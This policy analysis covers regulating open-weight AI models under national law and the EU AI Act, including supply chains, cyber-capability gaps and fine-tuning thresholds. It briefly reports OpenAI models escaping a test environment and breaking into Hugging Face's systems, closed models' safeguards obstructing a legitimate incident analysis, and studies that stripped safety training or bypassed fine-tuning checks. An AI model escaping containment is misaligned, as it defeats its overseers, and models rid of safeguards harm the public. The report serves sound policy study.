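# Regulating how open-weight AI models are adapted, hosted and used: what it gives a national government

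## What governments can still regulate after a model's weights are published

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and change. A handful of companies, most of them Chinese, make the strongest ones. Outside these companies' home countries, almost no government has a say in how the models are trained or whether they are released. But governments do have authority over people and companies on their own territory who adapt the models, sell access to them, build them into products or use them. National regulation of open-weight models mostly applies to these people and companies, although some laws, most notably the European Union's AI Act, also try to place duties on the foreign companies that trained the models.

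### What a download contains

The weights of a language model are a long list of numbers that store what the model learned in training. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model's predictions fit the training data. This takes a great deal of money and hardware, but copying the finished weights takes almost none. At one byte per number, a model with 700 billion parameters fills about 700 gigabytes, which is too much for a home computer but manageable for a rented server. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that smaller open-weight models run on a personal device.

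Most people instead use AI models through a company's servers. The user sends a request, the company's computers run the model, and only the answer comes back. A model available only in this way is called a closed model. Its developer can watch for misuse, control who has access, improve safeguards as weaknesses appear, and withdraw the model altogether, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The developer of a downloaded model can do none of this, which is much of the attraction for the person who downloads it. No data goes back to the developer, nobody else can alter or discontinue the model, and the only running cost is computing.

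In July 2026, Hugging Face, the American company whose website is the main repository for open weights, used an open-weight model to investigate a break-in. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) recounts how OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment broke into the company's systems. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion with leading closed models, but their safeguards interfered because the evidence consisted of real attack commands. It then ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 logged events in hours. A rule that kept such models out of a country would also deny them to the people who defend its computer systems.

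"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". Open-source software comes with its code and with standard permissions to change and redistribute it. Many AI models released as "open-source" lack the training data or part of the code, so outsiders can use and alter them but cannot rebuild them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that the weights matter most for regulation, because they are what a person needs to repurpose a model. It also expresses doubt that licences can substitute for law. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway.

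Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove its built-in safeguards. A regulator can order a manufacturer to recall a dangerous car part, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. A regulator who learns that a published model is dangerous therefore has to look at who holds, hosts and uses it.

### From the developer to the user

A government can compel people and companies on its territory, and it can set conditions for foreign companies that want to sell there. Beyond that, it needs other governments to cooperate. How much control this gives it over an open-weight model depends on where the parties between the original developer and the final user are located.

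Rakuten AI 3.0 is a useful example because much of its chain lies in Japan, which has no frontier developer. The online retail group Rakuten built the model under a programme backed by the Japanese economy ministry and released it in March 2026 (Rakuten, 2026). The chain appears to begin in China. The model has the same architecture as the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, according to the description of *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, a compressed copy of Rakuten's model. This does not prove that Rakuten started from DeepSeek's weights. But KOCPC, a technology blog that is scathing about the affair, reports that Rakuten at first left out DeepSeek's name and added a DeepSeek copyright notice after public criticism. If that is right, Rakuten probably did start from DeepSeek's weights.

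DeepSeek would then be the original developer, and Japan has little power over it. Japan cannot inspect the training or forbid the release. It can threaten to restrict any service DeepSeek sells to Japanese customers, but it has almost no leverage if DeepSeek only posts the weights on a foreign website.

The file sits in a repository, usually Hugging Face, which already hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models when Özcan and colleagues wrote in mid-2025. So many downloads pass through this one American company that its decisions matter everywhere. A government elsewhere can ask it to remove a model, or try to block the site at home. Neither step touches the copies that, as CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* notes, spread across mirror sites and peer-to-peer networks. (CFG, the Centre for Future Generations, is a think tank in Brussels.)

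Rakuten is a modifier, a party that alters someone else's model, most often by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data). It is a large Japanese company with a reputation to protect, and it accepted public support, to which the government could attach conditions. Few modifiers are as easy to find. Someone also made a compressed copy of Rakuten's model, which stores each number in fewer bits to save memory. That person or group was a modifier too, and could have been in any country.

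The next party is the inference host, which runs the model on its own or rented servers and gives others access. Rakuten is also a host, since its internal platform, the Rakuten AI Gateway, connects the group's other services to the model (Rakuten, 2025). Of all the parties that handle a model after publication, a host has the powers closest to those of a closed developer, because it can see the traffic and cut off a customer. A government can regulate hosts on its soil fairly easily, but their customers can often buy access to the same model from a host abroad.

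Rakuten's services are the deployers, organisations that use an AI system in their own work or offer its output to others. A bank that used the model to screen loan applications would also be a deployer. Deployers are the easiest in the chain for a government to reach, because they have addresses, licences and auditors and already answer to consumer, privacy and sector regulators. Users in Japan are subject to ordinary criminal law, but someone who runs a model on a private machine leaves little for the police to notice. Japan cannot reach users in other countries who target Japanese victims unless a foreign police force helps.

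Often much less of the chain is in the regulating country. Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, launched a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reports that Cursor confirmed the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, only after users had spotted references to Kimi. According to Cursor, about a quarter of the computing behind the finished model went into the Chinese base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Moonshot said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor used Kimi through a hosting company, Fireworks AI. For the Canadian or Australian government, the original developer is therefore Chinese, and the modifier and the host are American. Either government can directly reach only the local firms that subscribe to Cursor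 and their programmers, who could not have learned from the launch that the model was built on Kimi.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A government can use the gap between open and closed models to estimate how long it has before an ability that closed developers now keep behind safeguards becomes available without them. The gap also shows whose decisions the country depends on. Hedlin names GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable open-weight models of September 2026, and all four are Chinese. CFG estimates that models from Mistral, the leading European developer, are 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese systems. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. CFG warns Europe that adopting such models uncritically replaces one dependency with another.

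The best-documented estimate for cyberattacks comes from AISI, which in July 2026 put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw or breaking a cipher, at four levels of difficulty from technically minded novice to expert. On these, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. On one of these, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert around 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and they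 lack the active defenders of a well-protected real network. It may also have slightly underrated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

Price also matters. A full run on a range cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

Later tests found a similar gap. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a combined index from the research group Epoch AI to estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in October 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, from December 2026, concludes that the gap has broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's newest model, had its weights published in November and matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new and better-defended ranges. Neither model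 completed AISI's hardest range, but Kovacs reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026) that two newer closed models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have done so.

Open-weight models lag closed models by less in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on a common index and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached it. By that method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first part of the year. These figures measure the lag behind publicly available models; as Raschka notes, developers may have had equally strong models in private for longer.

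Even if the gap between open and closed models stays steady, the abilities that anyone can download keep growing. When British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 in July, it reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by October GLM-5.3 was turning Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each. In April, Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with comparable skills, to selected defenders. Five months later, the company judged that GLM-5.3 had been released "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse" (Fasano, Fleischer and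 colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, but the government testers found a similar problem with Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

A statute that takes two years to draft and pass will apply to models several generations newer than those lawmakers had in mind when they began. Rules for hosts, deployers or users stay useful longer than rules that name particular models, because those roles stay much the same when the models change.

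### Two questions to ask of any rule

A rule can bind the people who would cause some harms but not others. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the damage. Requiring anyone who modifies a model to test it properly binds the companies that would make this mistake. An extortion gang running the same model on a rented server will ignore the requirement, and paperwork from the country's hospitals and banks won't change what the gang can do. The requirements in many proposals are designed for careful companies, even though the danger they describe comes from such gangs.

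If one country requires its hosts to refuse certain requests, some customers will give up and others will move to a foreign host or download the weights. The share of the activity that moves out of the rule's reach is the rule's displacement. A domestic rule can be enough for a harm that happens at home, such as an unfair decision about a local job applicant. Cyberattacks cross borders, so a rule with high displacement does little to protect the country's own citizens from them. A national rule can have effects abroad if a company finds it simpler to change its product everywhere than to keep a separate version for one market, if a repository adopts the rule worldwide, or if larger countries copy it. The US and Chinese governments have the most direct influence over new releases, and Uren reports that both have signalled plans to rein in open-weight models.

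## What the EU AI Act asks of developers who release open models

The EU AI Act puts duties directly on the companies that train models, including those with no office in Europe. A Chinese developer that uploads weights to Hugging Face for people in the EU to download is a "provider", the Act's term for the party legally responsible, even if the download is free. Hugging Face does not become the provider by storing the file. This interpretation comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces this part of the Act and bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind companies. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

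The Act covers a release only if it happens in the course of a commercial activity. A company that gives away weights to attract customers almost certainly meets that test, while a university group that publishes a model purely for research may not. When the Commission set its size threshold, it excluded research-only models by non-commercial groups from its examples because it thought they weren't representative of the models the Act should cover.

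The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats everything a developer builds on the same large pre-training run as one model, so the later deadline seems to cover new versions of old open models too.

### Which models the duties cover

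The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that others can build into many products. Nobody can list all those tasks, so the Commission uses a rough numerical test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, and if it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify, however much compute its developer used, but an unusually versatile model can qualify even if it is below the threshold.

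For many language models, a developer can estimate the training compute from two figures:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters, and D the number of tokens, the fragments of text from which the model learns. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. A model small enough to run on a phone can come under the Act if its developer trains it on enough tokens. One of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters but passes the test, because training it on 36 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but fails, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, because its developer used only 3.3 trillion tokens.

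### What an open release escapes

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official online text as amended to July 2026, lists four main duties for every provider:

- Keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and hand this to the authorities on request.
- Give companies that want to build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties.
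- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting the notices by which rights-holders opt out of having their work mined for data.
- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using the template of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Providers must also cooperate with the authorities. Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there before placing a model on the EU market.

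An open release can free the developer from the first two duties and from the need for a representative. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a training summary because, according to the Commission, publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what data the developer used or how it dealt with copyright. These exemptions do not apply to systemic-risk models, the Act's category for the most advanced general-purpose models.

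| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Qualifying open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative (foreign providers) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification, risk assessment, incident reports, security | No | No | Yes |

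To qualify, a developer must meet conditions on the licence, on making money from the model and on what it publishes. The licence has to let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. A licence fails if it limits use to research, forbids redistribution or makes companies ask for a separate licence once they have a certain number of monthly users. The developer may require credit and may require anyone who redistributes the model to use the same terms. It may also check who is downloading the model, provided the check does not unfairly exclude people, for example by country of origin.

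The guidelines are not quite consistent on limits to use. One paragraph rules out any restriction beyond requiring users to give credit and to redistribute the model under matching terms, but a later one allows proportionate bans on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights. It is unclear whether a blanket ban on military use, like the one in Meta's licence, would be allowed.

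The developer also may not make money from access to the model itself. The Commission's definition of monetisation covers cases where commercial users must pay but academics do not, where the model works only with paid support, and where people can reach it only on the developer's own website, behind a paywall or surrounded by advertisements. It also covers collecting users' personal data as a condition of access, unless the data are used only to keep the model secure. The developer may sell optional extras, including premium versions, as long as the free model stays complete and usable. A developer can therefore post its weights and sell access to the model on its own servers, as many do.

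Finally, the developer has to publish the weights, a description of the architecture and information on use. The information on use covers at least the model's inputs and outputs, what it can and cannot do, and what someone needs to build it into a product. The developer does not have to publish the training data or training code, so many models that nobody outside the company could rebuild count as open-source under the Act.

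### Why the most advanced models lose the exemption

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU market or cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It presumes that a model is one of these models if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models.

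This count is cumulative. It includes fine-tuning by the developer and the compute used to generate unpublished training data. But if the developer "distilled" its model from another, meaning that it trained its model on the other's outputs, it can leave out the compute used to build that other model. A developer can therefore give its model some of a stronger model's abilities while counting only part of the compute that produced them.

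Under Recital 104 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 104*, transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to exempt a model with systemic risk from the Act's obligations. Lawmakers exempted other open models from some transparency requirements partly because an open release already gives outsiders a good deal of information about the model. Knowing a model's architecture does not stop someone from using it to break into a hospital's network, and publishing the weights makes misuse harder to control.

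Under Article 55, the provider of a systemic-risk model must test it, including with adversarial attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders. Lawmakers seem to have had closed models in mind. Once the weights are public, guarding them against theft serves no purpose. The Commission expects a provider to keep reducing risks for as long as the model is in use, but the developer of an open model can do this only for copies on its own servers. It may never hear of an incident involving a private copy. Most of the benefit of these duties therefore has to come from what the developer does before it releases the weights.

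A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has crossed or will cross 10^25 FLOP. Since companies plan their computing in advance, the notice can be due before training starts. The provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must prove this, and the duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to take a model out of the category, which is sensible for open models because users can remove the safeguards.

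The standard is the best models of the day rather than a fixed level of ability, which could help open-weight developers. The leading open models trail the best closed ones by some months, so a developer might argue that its model does not "match or exceed" the most advanced. If the Commission agreed, the model would leave the category and, with the right licence, become exempt again, even though its abilities would be no less dangerous than when closed models first reached them.

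The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a speaker who said that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. The speaker also said that the threshold should change over time and be supplemented with capability tests.

### A small model and Kimi K3

Another example in the guidelines is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is enough to make it a general-purpose model but only about 1/27 of the systemic-risk threshold. A small Korean company that uploaded it under a permissive licence and sold optional support would need a copyright policy and a training summary, and would have to cooperate if the authorities contacted it. If the licence allowed only research use, the company would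 also need both sets of documentation and a representative in the EU.

It is harder to tell whether Moonshot's Kimi K3 crosses the threshold. Large open-weight models often use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models P in the formula is the number in use. If Moonshot had trained K3 on 36 trillion tokens, the model would cross 10^25 FLOP at about 46 billion active parameters. With half as many tokens, it would take about 93 billion. Both token counts are illustrative assumptions, not Moonshot's figures. K3's strong test results are only weak evidence that it is over the threshold, as the DeepSeek example shows.

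If K3 is above the systemic-risk threshold, Moonshot has to notify the Commission, appoint a representative, write both sets of documentation and meet the Article 55 duties, whatever the model's licence. If K3 is below the threshold and has a qualifying licence, Moonshot only has to adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and cooperate with regulators, unless the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk.

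There are arguments for and against designating K3. It completed a simulated attack in the British and American tests, but the best American models got much further on average. The Commission can also consider how widely a model is used. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. People who download weights need not register with the developer, so this measure will understate an open model's reach.

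On either reading, Moonshot must publish a training summary, because K3 came out after August 2025. In early August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found only one summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. The lab also complained that summaries were very hard to find, so it could have missed some.

### The Commission's powers

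The Commission can now demand documents and information under Article 91, and can test a model or have others test it under Article 92. Article 93 covers corrective measures, up to taking a model off the market. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a small developer could in theory be fined more than its annual revenue, although the Commission has to consider the circumstances of each case.

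A provider can be punished simply for refusing to answer a request (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can also fine a provider for giving a false or misleading answer, or for denying it access to a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Before ordering measures, the AI Office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce a risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

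Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the Commission's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Providers that don't follow it must demonstrate compliance by other means and, according to the guidelines, can expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55. Two days later, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Some requests concerned safety and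 security, others copyright and transparency. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) explains that the requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation.

Cornelißen reports that most of the requests went to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. That may describe the Chinese open-weight developers better than OpenAI or Anthropic, with which the Commission says it is in close touch. Cornelißen notes that the Commission did not say whether either company had received a formal request, but Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as reported recipients of questions about internal security. Those questions came soon after closed models had escaped from test environments, which suggests that open-weight models such as Google's Gemma were not the Commission's main concern.

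Public information does not show whether Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba received a request, notified the Commission of a systemic-risk model or named a representative in the EU. The AI Office has been closely monitoring DeepSeek over concerns about government surveillance, military applications and misuse, according to an internal document described in MLex's *China's DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks*. MiniMax's training summary is the clearest public sign of a Chinese open-weight developer trying to comply.

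Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. In the same month, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers asked EU leaders to make sure that evaluations, removal from the market and fines would follow the requests. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as how much compute a company used. Outsiders can count an open model's parameters, but they have to take the developer's word for the number of training tokens.

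The AI Office has few people for this work. The unit that would use the new powers had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cited a New York Times figure of about 40 people in the AI safety unit, which matches Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the November letter, that found the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

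Forty specialists can question a few large companies closely, but they can't also test every new version from 30 or more developers, several of which release models every few months. If the office starts with the companies that have the most dangerous models, it will mostly deal with closed models, since those are more capable. Prioritising the companies that have told it least may mean starting with the Chinese developers. The mix of requests in August suggests that the office is trying to do some of both.

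Publishing a training summary is the one duty whose results anyone can check, and the summaries so far are poor. The AI Accountability Lab found 39 and believed that 20 models were missing one. It gave most of them a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in March, before the powers took effect, an official said some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information, including through the summary. *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* (Digital Watch) reports that Hugging Face, which also trains its own models, had published detailed information while leading commercial developers lagged, which suggests that a small open developer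 can produce a decent summary.

### What "recall" can mean for a file

On 11 September 2026 Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told a journalist who had asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen reports. OpenAI runs its strongest models on its own servers, so it could obey such an order by cutting off European customers.

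The European Commission's *Article 93* lists all three measures but does not define them. Elsewhere the Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, but not for models. Withdrawal means keeping a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting a system back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. The guidelines mention the power to recall a model but do not explain how a recall would work for copies people have already downloaded.

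If the Commission ordered Moonshot to recall Kimi K3, the company could delete the weights from its Hugging Face page, stop selling access to customers in the EU and ask the businesses it knows about to stop using the model. New users would lose the official download, and a European bank that had planned to use K3 would probably choose something else. But Moonshot could not delete the file from a private computer, or remove a fine-tuned version that a stranger had uploaded under another name. It might not even be able to withdraw permission, because a permissive licence lets every holder pass the model on. The Commission requires that freedom as a condition of the exemption for smaller models.

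Article 93 also creates a legal obstacle, because the Commission can direct these requests only to providers. A German hosting company that runs K3 for paying customers does not become its provider merely by holding a copy, and neither does the bank. To make them stop, the authorities would need a different rule, most likely one on AI systems or hosting services. For an open model, a recall order under Article 93 in practice only requires the developer to stop distributing and serving it. This limits use by law-abiding companies but does very little to stop criminals who already have the file.

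An order also takes time to prepare. Providers have procedural rights from EU product law, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex, an unofficial edition of the Act. The AI Office may also want to test the model and then hold a structured dialogue before issuing an order. People continue to download an open model during this process, and unlike a closed model, it can't be switched off completely at the end.

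A restriction would be fully effective only before the first upload. Because developers must notify the Commission of systemic-risk models, it may learn of one before training has finished, but it is less clear what it can do with that knowledge. Stan reported in August that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The New York Times, in Uuk's October summary, was more doubtful, describing July's break-in at Hugging Face as a murky area for enforcement because the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release. The guidelines encourage close informal cooperation during training, which may work with a company that wants European customers. But a developer that never notifies the Commission can publish its weights before the AI Office has reviewed any information about them.

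### Whether the exemption is a good idea

Lawmakers exempted open models because free models contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and because an open release already provides much of the transparency that the documentation duties are meant to secure. The guidelines repeat both reasons. Another argument for the exemption is that a small laboratory in Vietnam or Brazil that gives a model away earns nothing from European downloads, and might exclude the EU in its licence rather than pay for a representative there.

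The argument from competition has become stronger since the Act passed. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an analysis of the position of Chinese developers in Europe, recounts how American export controls briefly took an Anthropic model offline in June 2026, which reminded European companies that a foreign supplier can cut them off overnight. Companies that run a model on their own hardware avoid that risk, and it can be much cheaper. The Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek-V3. But if the strongest Chinese models were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, their developers get nothing from the exemption, which mainly helps developers of smaller models and the companies that build on them.

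However, weights are a poor substitute for documentation. A European company cannot tell from them which tests the developer ran or what it found, and it needs to know both before it builds a product on the model. If a developer breaks the rules, the company can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). But an exempt developer breaks no rule by withholding its test results, and the company that builds on its model must still meet its own duties.

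The relief also applies regardless of company size, so Alibaba gets the same treatment for a qualifying small model as a group of students would. The burden rises steeply with a small increase in training compute. The developer of an open model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP needs a copyright policy and a training summary, but at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP the developer must meet every obligation in the Act's chapter on general-purpose models.

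Most of this dispute is about paperwork. The risk of dangerous uses depends far more on where the systemic-risk threshold is set, and on whether the Commission designates capable models below it, than on whether small open models are exempt. Losing the requirement for an EU representative is more serious, because without one the AI Office has nobody in the EU to contact about a missing training summary, and a foreign company with no European business can ignore its letters. Restoring this duty for large companies would cost Alibaba very little and would not affect the students.

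## When fine-tuning makes a company legally responsible for a model

Under the EU AI Act, a company that adapts someone else's model can become a provider, with duties of its own, but only if it changes the model heavily. Very few companies will make changes that large. A much smaller change can make a company liable for injuries, because the EU's new product liability rules contain no compute threshold.

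### The one-third rule

Under the EU AI Act, fine-tuning a general-purpose model can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify when whoever fine-tuned it becomes the new model's provider. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

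The test applies only to anyone other than the model's original developer, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines. When a company fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's service, it can be unclear which of them modified the model, and the Commission takes into account who controls the weights. A company that has downloaded the weights controls its own copy, so it will normally count as the modifier.

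Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The formula C ≈ 6 × P × D gives:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A third of this is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Each further token of training takes 6 × 70 billion operations, so a modifier would reach the threshold after 5 trillion tokens. A hospital group that fine-tuned the model on 100 million tokens of medical text would use 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. At the speed the Commission assumes for an H100 chip in one of its examples, a single chip would finish the hospital group's training in about a day, and a thousand chips would reach the threshold in about seven weeks.

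| For the 70-billion-parameter model | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6.3 × 10^24 | 15 trillion |
| Threshold if the original compute is known | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5 trillion |
| Threshold if it is unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | 79 billion |
| Fixed threshold in the 2025 draft | 3 × 10^21 | 7 billion |
| The hospital group's fine-tuning | 4.2 × 10^19 | 100 million |

Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original developer used, and the developer of an exempt open model does not have to document it. If a modifier cannot reasonably know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a substitute threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP (3.3 × 10^24) for a systemic-risk model, or a third of 10^23 FLOP (3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

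In the example, the threshold would fall from 5 trillion tokens to about 79 billion. The hospital group would still be far below it, but a company that trained the model thoroughly in a new language might not be. A developer that doesn't disclose how much training it did can therefore expose the companies that build on its model to the lower threshold, though they can usually avoid it by making a reasonable estimate.

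The Commission chose a proportion because the same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a larger model, and it did not want to discourage people from modifying small ones. Its draft had used a fixed threshold, which Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* puts at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. For the model in the example, the final threshold is 700 times higher.

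### What a modifier has to do above the threshold

A modifier that becomes a provider is responsible only for its own change. Its technical documentation covers the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary cover the data it added. If it is outside the EU, it also needs a representative there. The exemption for open releases can remove some of this work, but not if the original model has systemic risk. In that case the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the extra duties for such models. The Commission's reason is that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect the risk.

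Cursor's Composer 2 seems to be over the threshold. If Cursor's figures are right, it used about three times as much compute as went into the base model, Kimi K2.5, which is nine times the threshold. Cursor would therefore be a provider if it offered the model in the EU. Some of that compute may not count, because for models without systemic risk the Commission includes only compute that directly updates the parameters. Coding models often learn by attempting tasks repeatedly, and the compute used to generate the attempts may be excluded. But Cursor would fall below the threshold only if more than eight-ninths of its compute were excluded. The Commission wrote in 2025 that few modifications would meet its test at first and that the number might grow.

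A modifier can also turn an ordinary model into one with systemic risk, for which the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Under the guidelines, the compute behind any existing weights counts towards a model's cumulative total. If the original model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the modifier uses a third as much again, the total is about 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP. The modifier would apparently have to notify the Commission, although the original developer never had to.

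A company may become a model's provider without training anything. This happens when a developer releases a model outside the EU and clearly rules out its use in the EU, but the company builds it into a product for the European market anyway. Because the company has made no modification that would limit its duties, it would presumably have to answer for the whole model, including a summary of training data it has never seen. A European company should therefore check the licence of a foreign open model for such an exclusion before building on it.

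### Compute as a measure of risk

Safety researchers worry most about fine-tuning that removes a model's safety training, which is also one of the cheapest changes to make. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews studies in which researchers did this at low cost and largely preserved the model's abilities. In another study, researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 follow harmful instructions, and got past the checks on their training data. A modifier can make changes like these with a tiny fraction of the compute in the one-third rule.

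Changes that use little or no training compute can also make a model much more capable. One of the studies Williams and colleagues review measured improvements by the extra training compute needed to achieve the same result. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase, and many were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Some of the techniques involve no training, such as "scaffolding", which is software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. Scaffolding therefore counts as zero under the Commission's test.

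These studies date from 2023 and 2024. Developers now do much more of this work themselves before release, so outsiders may find fewer easy gains. The safeguards on open models are still easy to remove, however. Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases in which a modified model had caused harm, perhaps because harm is hard to trace to a particular modification.

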